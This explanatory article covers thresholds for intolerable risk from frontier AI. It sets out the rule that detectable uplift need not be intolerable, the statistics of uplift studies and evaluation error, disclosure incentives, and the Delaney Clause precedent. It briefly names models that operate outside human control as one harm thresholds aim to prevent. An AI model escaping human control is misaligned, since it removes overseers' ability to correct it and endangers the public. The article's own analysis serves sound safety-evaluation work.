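# Small detectable capability gains and the threshold of intolerable AI risk

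## What is an intolerable-risk threshold, and what is the rule about small gains?

An intolerable-risk threshold is the point at which the severe risk posed by an AI model counts as unacceptable. The developer of a model that reaches it must reduce the risk, for instance with stronger safeguards against misuse, or hold the model back. AI companies and governments set these thresholds mainly for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The harms they aim to prevent include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models that operate outside human control.

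Anyone applying such a limit has to decide cases like this hypothetical one. A developer gives two groups of volunteers the same test of hazardous biological knowledge. One group may search the internet, and the other may search it and also use the developer's new model. The internet group averages 40% and the model group 44%. Has the model breached the threshold? The 4-point difference might be luck. It might be real but bring nobody closer to a weapon. Or it might be an early sign of something worse, which a harder test would reveal.

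### What the companies promised in Seoul

The wording comes from the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

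The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a commitment to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

Companies may still go ahead with a model that crosses the threshold if their safeguards bring the remaining risk back under it. They have promised not to develop or deploy the model only if no mitigation can do that. They also promised to monitor whether a model has breached the threshold and how close it is to doing so. To monitor how close it is, they have to track small gains, because a model that helps people slightly more than its predecessor did is closer to the threshold, even if it is still far from it.

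The commitments leave companies to set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as home governments, and specify no number. Each company is expected to explain how it arrived at its thresholds and to give examples of situations that would be intolerable. It may define the thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model will be used. The one formal requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

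The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc, and tradeoffs between benefits and risks harder to weigh. That seems right, especially for small gains. A developer that has just spent a great deal of money on a model and then sees a 4-point difference is badly placed to decide then how many points are too many.

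### Capability, risk and uplift

The Seoul text allows two kinds of limit. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do or help someone do. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 policy set one at the point where a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. A risk threshold concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. A hypothetical one is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people.

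A developer can test a model for a capability before release. To apply a risk threshold, it must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get the materials and what would stop them, and nobody has good figures for these. A model can have a dangerous capability and still pose little risk. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that passes on knowledge of CBRN weapons to novices who have no way of acquiring the materials. The chance of a successful attack is near zero, so one might tolerate the risk. They would still set the threshold conservatively, because reliable estimates of that chance do not exist. They treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk that avoids the compounding uncertainty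 of likelihood estimates.

Most developers also use capability thresholds, which they set out in a responsible scaling policy, a published policy that ties stronger safeguards to rising model capability. Anthropic uses that phrase as a title, while OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these policies describe dangerous capability levels, which the developer compares with test results. Some regulators also set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to state in advance, but it is an even rougher proxy for risk than capability, and Raman and colleagues see it as most useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

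These test results often measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task when they have the model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the tools or information the comparison group has. In a typical uplift study of weapons risk, some participants work on a task with the internet alone and others with the internet and a model. Experts then rate the work on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' ratings. In the invented case above, the baseline is internet search and the uplift is 4 percentage points.

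Percentage points measure the absolute difference between two percentages. An increase from 40% to 44% is 4 percentage points, but it is also a 10% increase, since 4 is a tenth of 40. A developer that announces a "10% gain" could therefore mean an increase from 40% to 44% or from 40% to 50%.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. A model that shows a 4-point gain over internet search might show only a 1-point gain over a good specialist textbook. Raman and colleagues think internet search is a sensible starting point when the concern is a large pool of people with little training. For skilled attackers, they suggest textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open internet. The aim in each case is to measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it.

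### The rule

Raman and colleagues give a two-part rule about small gains, which their heading summarizes fairly: "Minimal Increases to Risk Should be Detectable, but not Necessarily Intolerable".

Under the first half of the rule, an intolerable-risk threshold should not be so low that it includes "anything detectable by any means available" or "anything statistically significant". A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely if there were no real effect. The reasons given are that such a threshold would punish developers for measuring carefully, and that a statistically significant effect can be tiny.

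Under the second half of the rule, developers should not ignore small gains, which may indicate other hazardous capabilities. They should look further for risk, either more broadly (other tasks, other kinds of harm) or in more depth. They should also invest in mitigation before the gains become substantial. Raman and colleagues add that responsible scaling policies are typically designed to do this.

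Under the rule, detecting a 4-point gain does not amount to a breach, but the developer may not release the model as though the test had found nothing. It must investigate further and start work on safeguards.

The rule excludes a threshold that treats a gain as intolerable merely because some instrument detected it. In the first half, Raman and colleagues do not claim that every small gain is tolerable, since the heading includes the word "necessarily". The rule also allows strict thresholds, so a company could set its limit at 5 points if it had an argument for that number.

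The rule is also of little use where harm is not measured by degree. For toxic content, the same paper's recommended threshold is that the model complies with requests for illegal material. That threshold has no baseline against which to measure uplift, so the size of a gain is hardly relevant. The rule suits capabilities that a developer can score on a scale, especially weapons knowledge.

### Detectable, substantial, severe

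Behind the rule stands a scale with three levels. Raman and colleagues develop it most fully in their case study of CBRN weapons.

| Level of gain | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | An evaluation can tell the gain apart from no gain, whatever its size | Look for risk more broadly or deeply, and begin mitigation |
| Substantial | Greater than merely detectable, short of severe | The intolerable-risk threshold sits at about this level |
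| Severe | For CBRN weapons, roughly that the model brings a non-expert up to the level of a human expert | The level from which the threshold should keep its distance |

Raman and colleagues deliberately leave a margin of safety between the threshold and the severe level because risk estimates are uncertain, tests may fail to reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards were easy to get around at the time of writing. They think the margin matters most when developers plan to publish a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), since nobody can recall the weights after release.

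The scale's weak point is its middle term, "substantial". Raman and colleagues define it as "something greater than detectable" and expressly decline to analyze the word legally. This sets a minimum but no specific size. A large, careful study can also detect a smaller gain than a quick one can, so if "substantial" meant only "a little more than we can detect", each improvement in testing would lower the intolerable-risk threshold. That would bring back the problem that the first half of the rule is meant to prevent. The definition works only alongside actual figures, which the paper provides for CBRN weapons, chiefly a gain of 25 percentage points.

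The paper is also not quite consistent about where "substantial" falls. A footnote to its guidance on uncertainty equates any substantial increase in capability or risk with a "critical" level, which it puts distinctly below the intolerable one. But the recommendation on margins of safety and the whole CBRN case study place the intolerable-risk threshold at approximately the substantial level. The second reading deserves more weight because it appears twice and the numerical thresholds are based on it, while the footnote concerns the narrower question of when regulators should keep a model out of sensitive uses such as processing health records.

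Other people use "substantial" differently. As Raman and colleagues point out, Anthropic had described its own red line for CBRN weapons as a "substantial lowering of barriers". That line was a non-expert reaching expert level, which is "severe" on the Berkeley scale. Two documents can therefore both set the limit at "substantial" but allow quite different amounts of help.

### Two senses of "significant"

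"Significant" is even more misleading, because it has both a technical and an everyday meaning. In statistics, a result is significant if chance alone would seldom produce it, which depends heavily on how many people took part. Suppose the volunteers in the invented case simply pass or fail. With 25 in each group, 10 passes in one and 11 in the other give rates of 40% and 44%, and one person accounts for the whole difference. With 5,000 in each group, the same rates would be very hard to attribute to chance. In everyday speech, a significant gain is one large enough to matter, and the gain here is 4 percentage points however many volunteers take part.

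The rule uses "significant" in the statistical sense when it rejects thresholds at "anything statistically significant", but the footnote that Raman and colleagues attach to this passage uses it to mean "big enough to worry about". Their example of something "detectable" yet less than "significant" is a 10% increase on a single dimension such as accuracy or completeness. (The footnote doesn't specify whether the 10% is absolute or relative.) The example makes good sense with that second meaning but little sense with the statistical one, since a 10% increase may or may not be statistically significant depending on the size of the study. A reader who missed the switch could think that the paper treats statistical significance as a higher bar than detectability, when for most tests the two are nearly the same.

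The distinction matters because the word appears in the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's 2024 threshold referred to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic training. That is a demanding condition in the everyday sense of the word, but in the statistical sense any real effect will meet it if the study is large enough, which is the kind of threshold the Berkeley rule warns against. A similar mistake is possible with the paper's own CBRN threshold, under which a model is intolerable if it is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources. A note to that threshold suggests that evaluators estimate the increase by expert ratings, a statistical-significance test or both. A significance test can help establish that there is an increase, but it cannot establish that the increase is substantial.

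### Where the rule comes from and what weight it has

The rule is non-binding academic advice. The first draft came out in November 2024, after a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November. The authors revised it after a virtual workshop on 16 December and comments by email, and the published version dates from February 2025. Participants in the two meetings came from universities, industry, civil society and government, but according to the acknowledgments they do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. The paper represents its authors' views, not the university's. The consultation makes it less likely that the paper overlooks an obvious objection, but it is not evidence that the participants agreed on this particular rule.

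Raman and colleagues call their paper a starting point for other people's deliberations. They aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and recommend erring on the side of safety while data are scarce. They oppose setting thresholds at the merely detectable because they want thresholds that stop releases, not because they are lenient about AI risk. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, June 2025), the same five authors object that companies alone decide where their thresholds lie and whether a model has crossed them. They want independent bodies to help set the limits, and they want developers to be ready to refuse a release when a model approaches one.

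In August 2025, Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

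## Why not draw the line at any detectable or statistically significant gain?

Raman and colleagues give one short paragraph of reasons for rejecting the simplest threshold, which would make a gain intolerable as soon as a test detected it. Under that threshold, nobody would have to argue about how much help is too much, and developers could not dismiss an awkward result as small. It may sound like common sense for a risk as grave as biological weapons. Statisticians and economists were working on the reasons for rejecting it long before Raman and colleagues, and the United States once came close to trying such a rule in its food law.

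### What a significance test can tell a developer

A significance test begins by assuming that the model makes no difference. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. (A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the model is harmless, though people often read it that way.)

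Suppose volunteers take a pass-fail test, and half of them pass with the internet alone. The table gives three hypothetical results, with p-values from the standard test for comparing two proportions. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of gains compatible with the data.

| Volunteers per group | Pass rate without model | Pass rate with model | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
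|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 53% | 0.55 | −7 to 13 points |
| 2,500 | 50% | 53% | 0.03 | 0.2 to 6 points |
| 20 | 40% | 60% | 0.2 | −10 to 50 points |

The first two rows show the same gain of 3 points, which is significant only in the larger study. In the third row, where the baseline is 40%, the gain is 20 points but is not significant, because 20 people per group are too few to rule out chance. If the threshold were any statistically significant gain, the 3-point gain in the larger study would cross it and the 20-point gain would not.

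That is backwards, because the small study has not shown its model to be safe. Its confidence interval runs up to 50 points, well above the 25 points at which Raman and colleagues would set the threshold for an intolerable gain in weapons capability. In a footnote, they suggest a better test, in which the developer compares the confidence interval with the threshold and runs a larger study if the two overlap. With a 25-point threshold, the model in the study of 2,500 per group passes this test, while the study of 20 per group is inconclusive.

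The American Statistical Association (ASA) warned against this kind of mistake in 2016. One of the six principles in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) is that statistical significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect. Wasserstein and Lazar add that a trivial difference can be significant if the study is large or the measurements are very precise. Another principle is that nobody should base a business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The ASA accepts that practical decisions often require a yes or a no, as a decision to release a model does. Its statement is therefore a reason not to let the p-value alone decide, but it doesn't help determine how large a gain should count.

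Requiring large studies would fix the problem in the third row of the table but worsen the one in the second. A new model that explains science slightly better than a search engine will help people slightly. Smaller gains take more volunteers to detect, but with enough volunteers, a study would find some gain in nearly any capable model. Whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend mostly on the size of the study and very little on how dangerous the model is.

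### What happens when a developer runs many tests

Developers seldom run only one test. Raman and colleagues recommend testing enough scenarios to cover different weapons materials and levels of attacker skill, so a thorough developer might easily make 20 comparisons.

If the model makes no difference to any of them, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of the 20 is significant is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Half of the false alarms would be apparent drops in performance, but the chance of at least one false gain is still about 40%. Tests of the same model usually overlap, which tends to lower this figure, though it stays above the rate for a single test. Under a rule that treats any significant gain as a breach, a developer that tested a harmless model thoroughly would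 often have to hold it back.

The simplest statistical correction for this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must reach a p-value below 0.0025. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction makes a test more likely to miss real effects. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of a certain size at the ordinary 5% level, the correction lowers that chance to about 41%. To get back to 80%, the developer would need almost twice as many volunteers. One milder method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results flagged as significant. It misses fewer real effects but allows some of the flagged results to be wrong.

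Missing more real gains to avoid false alarms is a bad trade in safety testing, because overlooking a dangerous capability is generally worse than investigating a harmless one. The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm stops a release, the developer needs a strict statistical correction and will miss real gains. If it only prompts a closer look, the developer can keep the tests sensitive and accept some wasted effort. This is the best statistical reason for separating the detection of a gain from the judgment that it is intolerable.

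Running many tests also makes it easier to report results selectively. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran, because p-values selected from a larger set are close to meaningless. Researchers usually select the significant results, but a developer facing a zero threshold would be tempted to report the comparisons that showed no significant gain.

### The incentive to measure less

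In the earlier example of a model that raises the pass rate from 50% to 53%, a study with 200 volunteers per group has about a 9% chance of finding a significant gain. The chance rises to 56% with 2,500 per group and 99% with 10,000. If any significant gain counts as a breach, and a breach costs the developer $100 million in delay, then moving from 200 volunteers per group to 2,500 raises the developer's expected cost of delay from $9 million to $56 million, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

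A developer can save this money without committing fraud. It can recruit fewer volunteers, score their work more coarsely, or set tasks so hard that both groups fail. Each choice has an innocent explanation, such as the budget or the schedule, so it is hard for an outsider to object.

Economists have studied a similar problem, how disclosure duties affect what firms learn about their own products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In the simplest case, where testing is free, buyers assume that a seller who stays silent without a duty to disclose has tested its product and is hiding a bad result. A duty to disclose lets a silent seller plausibly claim that it never tested.

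*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that testing costs money, and that it costs some firms more than others. In an invented example that illustrates the model, a product is equally likely to be fairly safe or fairly dangerous. A firm earns $16 million if buyers know its product is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they must assume the average.

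Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $16 million or $4 million, an average of $10 million. A firm that does not test earns $9 million, so the test is worth $1 million. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with bad results stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from a firm that never tested. They become suspicious of all silent firms, and if half the firms test, a silent firm earns about $7.1 million. A firm that tests then earns $16 million or $7.1 million, an average of about $11.6 million, so the test is worth about $4.4 million. A firm whose test costs $2 million will therefore run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

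Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could find no simple condition that determines which. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more.

Only some forms of liability change the result. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms in the model take enough care to escape liability, so the disincentive to test remains. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was, and buyers no longer need to know the risk because they expect compensation. The disclosure rule then makes no difference, and the firm has its own reason to learn how much its product is likely to cost it in compensation.

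Some of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. In the model, buyers bear the harm, so they pay less for a product they suspect is harmful. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers, and customers may not care much whether the developer tested, which weakens the commercial reason to test. Strict liability would also work less well, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its worth. However, the model also assumes that firms decide how much care to take before they learn the risk. An AI developer can use test results to improve its safeguards, so testing is more valuable than the model implies.

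A zero threshold is also harsher than a duty to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing always has some value even under mandatory disclosure, because favorable results attract customers. Under a zero threshold, a developer that tests and finds nothing may release its model, but it could have done that without testing. Unless customers or governments reward a clean result, the developer gains nothing by testing and risks being barred from release.

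### Would compulsory testing remove the incentive?

One reply is to make testing compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle, arguing that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, it should also make them disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. They note that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and did not require a test of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic.

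An AI regulator would have more to specify: the number of volunteers, their training, the time allowed, the baseline, the scoring and how hard the developer must try to bring out the model's abilities. Even a fully specified test can detect gains only above a certain size, say 6 points. "Any detectable gain" would then mean roughly "a gain of 6 points or more", and the regulator would have chosen that number through the testing budget. It would do better to choose the number openly and defend it.

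Independent testers are a more promising answer because they have no product launch at stake when they find something. But they still depend on the developer for access to the model before release, and a developer that fears any finding at all has reason to limit that access.

Official testing may also displace testing by competitors. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, modelled firms that test their rivals' products, hoping to get them blocked from sale. When a regulator tests too, rivals test less, and firms may put less effort into meeting the standard. Relying on rivals works best with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality. The leading AI companies arguably fit that description, but a company cannot easily test a rival's model before release, which is when an intolerable-risk threshold matters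 most.

Compulsory and independent testing therefore weaken the incentive argument but do not eliminate it. They do not affect the statistical argument, because an honest tester with 2,500 volunteers per group would still find the 3-point gain statistically significant and have to classify it as intolerable.

### What evidence there is from AI developers

There is little direct evidence that AI developers test less to avoid a threshold. The closest evidence concerns Anthropic, which rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that one justification for the change was Anthropic's incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one under the old policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

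This admission deserves some weight, since companies rarely volunteer that their own safety policy tempted them to understate a risk. But it concerns what a developer declares, not how hard it looks for risks, and it doesn't prove that anyone acted on the incentive. The justification also suits a company that wants lighter obligations. The critical post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

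The old thresholds were also far above the smallest detectable gain. If they created this temptation, a threshold that nearly every new model would cross should create a stronger one. But this is an inference from one company's account of its own incentives, and the incentive argument still rests mainly on theory.

### A precedent: the Delaney Clause

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause as part of an amendment on food additives. The clause barred regulators from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, with no exception for small doses or small risks.

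The clause applied to pesticides indirectly. Regulators could permit residues of a cancer-causing pesticide on raw crops after weighing risks against benefits. But if processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, it could count as an additive in the processed food. According to the agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not register a carcinogenic pesticide for a use that left it concentrated and detectable in processed food. A farmer might therefore be allowed to use a pesticide on tomatoes sold fresh but not on tomatoes for ketchup.

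Because the legal test depended on detection, the ban widened as science improved. Chemists learned to measure residues in parts per billion and then per trillion, and further animal studies showed that chemicals already on the market could cause cancer. Four pesticides, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, became the test case. According to ELR's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a summary in a law reporter, there was no evidence that they caused cancer when the EPA first allowed them in processed food. By 1988 the agency had found that they did, although the chemicals and the law were the same as before.

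In October 1988 the EPA tried to read an exception into the clause, announcing that it would permit residues that posed only a "de minimis", or trivial, risk. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the EPA generally took this to mean that a lifetime of exposure would add no more than a one-in-a-million chance of cancer.

The courts refused to allow such exceptions. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected one for two cosmetic dyes under a matching clause on colour additives, although the government estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than one in 19 billion. Another appeals court ruled against the EPA on the four pesticides in July 1992, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might face bans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*.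 William Reilly, who had led the agency until that January, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

Congress settled the matter in August 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act. The legal scholar Frank Cross explains that the act exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. That standard leaves room for judgement about the size of a risk. The clause still governs other food additives.

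### The case for zero tolerance

The clause had serious defenders. The 1989 Los Angeles Times article *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* criticized the EPA's exception for giving broad discretion to a "highly politicized" agency, which had already used it to keep Alar, a growth regulator, and captan, a fungicide, in use on fruit and vegetables. If an agency can decide which risks are negligible, manufacturers will argue that theirs are. A flat ban prevents this by removing the agency's discretion. A ban was also reasonable in 1958 because nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen.

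Both points apply to AI, the first more strongly, because the EPA was a public body, while an AI developer deciding whether its own model's gain is "substantial" has a great deal of money at stake. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, grants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is fair to worry about vague and flexible policies, since they leave room for motivated reasoning, but he replies that AI changes fast.

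Fixing the limit in advance is a good way to reduce discretion, but the limit need not be zero. A threshold of 10 or 25 points is just as definite, provided that the developer commits to the test and the scoring beforehand. A better argument for zero is that nobody knows how much harm a small gain would cause. The EPA could at least try to estimate how many cancers a dose of pesticide would cause, but nobody can convert a 3-point gain on a biology test into a number of deaths. Nobody can therefore show that the gain is negligible, as the EPA claimed the risk from its four pesticides was. Users may also find ways to get more out of a model after its release, whereas a small pesticide residue stays small. In these respects, a zero threshold seems more reasonable for AI than the Delaney Clause was for food.

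In other respects the comparison makes a zero threshold look worse. Many food additives do not cause cancer, so the clause left manufacturers plenty to sell. Hardly any capable new model would show a gain of exactly zero on a sensitive enough test, so a zero threshold, applied honestly, would stop nearly all of them. Manufacturers also had less to gain by not testing their products, because anyone could buy a jar of ketchup and send it to a laboratory. Before a model's release, only the developer and those it allows can test it. The history of the clause is therefore good evidence that a detection-based limit tightens as instruments improve, but poor evidence about whether firms would stop measuring.

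The Delaney Clause was also a statute, so when the EPA found it unworkable, the agency lost in court and had to wait for Congress to act. Most AI thresholds are in voluntary policies, which companies can rewrite when they become inconvenient. A zero threshold in such a policy would lack the rigidity that the clause's defenders valued, and a developer would have reason to rewrite it the first time a careful study found a 3-point gain.

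## How small a gain can an evaluation resolve?

Detecting a 3-point gain takes a very careful study, and most evaluations are too coarse to do it. An evaluation's resolution is the smallest difference that can be reliably distinguished from noise or rounding. It depends on how finely the evaluators score, how many people and questions they sample, and whether the test measures the ability that matters. More data reduces sampling error and often makes up for coarse scoring, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

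### Coarse scores

A test with ten equally weighted items can produce only scores that are multiples of 10%, and a whole-number rating out of ten has the same limit. Suppose an expert rates two plans, one worth 60 on a 100-point scale and the other, written with a model's help, worth 64. Rounding to the nearest mark, the expert gives both a 6, so the measured gain is 0. If the plans are worth 62 and 66, the expert gives a 6 and a 7, so the measured gain is 10 points. A true gain of 4 points in one score can therefore show up only as 0 or 10.

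Averaging many ratings can recover the 4 points. If the volunteers' plans vary widely in quality, a 4-point improvement moves about four in ten plans across a rounding boundary. Those plans' ratings rise by 10 points and the rest stay the same, so the average rises by 4. Rounding also adds little noise. If the plans' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (roughly their typical distance from the average), rounding to the nearest 10 raises it to only 20.2. Scoring in steps of 10 therefore doesn't justify ignoring a smaller gain in a group's average.

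This works only if the scores vary. If every plan in the internet group is worth 60 and every plan in the model group 64, perfectly consistent raters will round them all to 6, and even a thousand ratings will show no gain. A little inconsistency among the raters would help, because they would give a 7 more often to a plan worth 64 than to one worth 60.

Averaging also fails when the raters share a bias that favors one group. Suppose they all reward polished writing, and this adds 5 points to any plan that a model helped to write. A real gain of 4 points then looks like 9, and no gain looks like 5. More ratings from the same kind of rater make the estimate more precise but leave it 5 points too high. A bias that affects both groups equally, such as general harshness, cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other.

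*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites evidence that automated graders give higher scores to models from their own family. It also calls for developers to report whether human graders knew which answers came from a model and how closely the graders agreed. Hiding which answers came from a model protects against bias better than checking agreement, because graders who share a bias will agree with one another.

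### Luck in the questions

Even a perfectly scored test covers only some of the questions that an evaluator could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set and asks how far the score might have moved with a different sample. The standard error measures this. For a proportion, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, it is

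√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score carries a margin of about plus or minus 10 points.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain error. If the two models answered separate sets of 100 questions, the margin on the difference is √2 times the margin on either score, or about 14 points. With sets of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points for one score and a little over 4 for the difference. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

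The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a test of school mathematics, are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correct standard error on MGSM was nearly twice what the formula gives. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, it was three times what the formula gives.

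Evaluators often understate their margins of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as stated. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

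### Comparing models on the same questions

An evaluator can detect a smaller gain with the same number of questions by giving both models the same test and comparing their answers question by question. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference between their scores.

Two unrelated models that each score about 50% would disagree on about 50 questions in 100, which gives the 14-point margin above. If they disagree on only 25, the margin falls to about 10 points. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so this paired comparison usually narrows the margin, and it requires no extra testing.

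Asking each question several times makes still smaller gains detectable, because it averages out the variation in a model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For two typical models scoring near 50%, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as independent. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

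However, repeating an evaluation cannot show how the models would have done on other questions. A developer that runs the same 100 questions 50 times may get almost the same score each time, but cannot tell from this whether the questions happened to suit the model. Wang criticises evaluations that report only the variation between runs, since they leave out the error from the choice of questions.

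These methods make it fairly easy to detect that a new model knows slightly more than the last one. They help much less with measuring uplift, which requires human participants. A volunteer who has completed a task using the internet cannot forget it and repeat it with the model, so most uplift studies compare two separate groups.

### How many people an uplift study needs

The number of people depends on the size of the gain that the study must be able to find. It also depends on the study's power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if the gain is really that large. By convention researchers aim for 80% power, with the usual 5% level for significance. The number needed in each group is then approximately

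n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / d²

where d is the gain and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of individual scores in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a pass-fail result, the variance is p(1 − p). For a rating, it is the square of the standard deviation. The table applies the formula to pass rates near 50% and to ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points.

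| True gain | People per group, pass or fail | People per group, rated score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | about 2,450 | about 390 |
| 10 points | about 390 | about 63 |
| 25 points | about 60 | about 11 |

Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gain, detecting a 10-point gain takes about six times as many people as detecting a 25-point gain. Reliably detecting a 4-point gain would take almost 5,000 volunteers in total if each were scored only as pass or fail.

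A study that compares ratings needs far fewer people than one that compares pass rates, because reducing ratings to pass or fail loses information. But the size of the reduction depends on how much the ratings vary. If their standard deviation is 30 points instead of 20, a study needs about 141 people per group to find a 10-point gain. A developer should therefore estimate the variation in a pilot study before deciding how many people to recruit.

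At 80% power, a study misses one real gain in five. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, think this rate is too high when a missed gain could help someone cause a catastrophe, and ask for at least 95% power. That increases the sample sizes in the table from 390 people to about 640, and from 63 to about 104. They also criticise existing uplift studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for inadequate samples and missing control groups.

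The argument for more statistical power is sound, but it makes small gains even more expensive to detect. Developers can reduce the cost by using ratings, or by recruiting volunteers with similar backgrounds so that scores vary less. However, results from a narrower group are less likely to apply to other people who might misuse the model.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

Adding questions to an evaluation makes the score more precise, but it doesn't shrink the effects of prompt wording, settings, the tools available to the model or its earlier exposure to the test. All of these can change a score, so a large study can precisely measure something other than what it was meant to measure.

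Memorised answers and refusals can each shift a score by more than the 3-point margin on a test with 1,000 questions. Suppose a model would normally get half the questions right. If it has memorised the answers to 10% of them from its training data, its score rises by 5 points. If it instead refuses to answer 20% of them, and the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, its score falls by 10 points.

Trying to reduce noise can itself change the score. Evaluators can lower a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from one third to certainty, so its average score is 67%. With the randomness turned off, the model always gives its more probable answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions. The score rises to 75% even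 though the model is the same.

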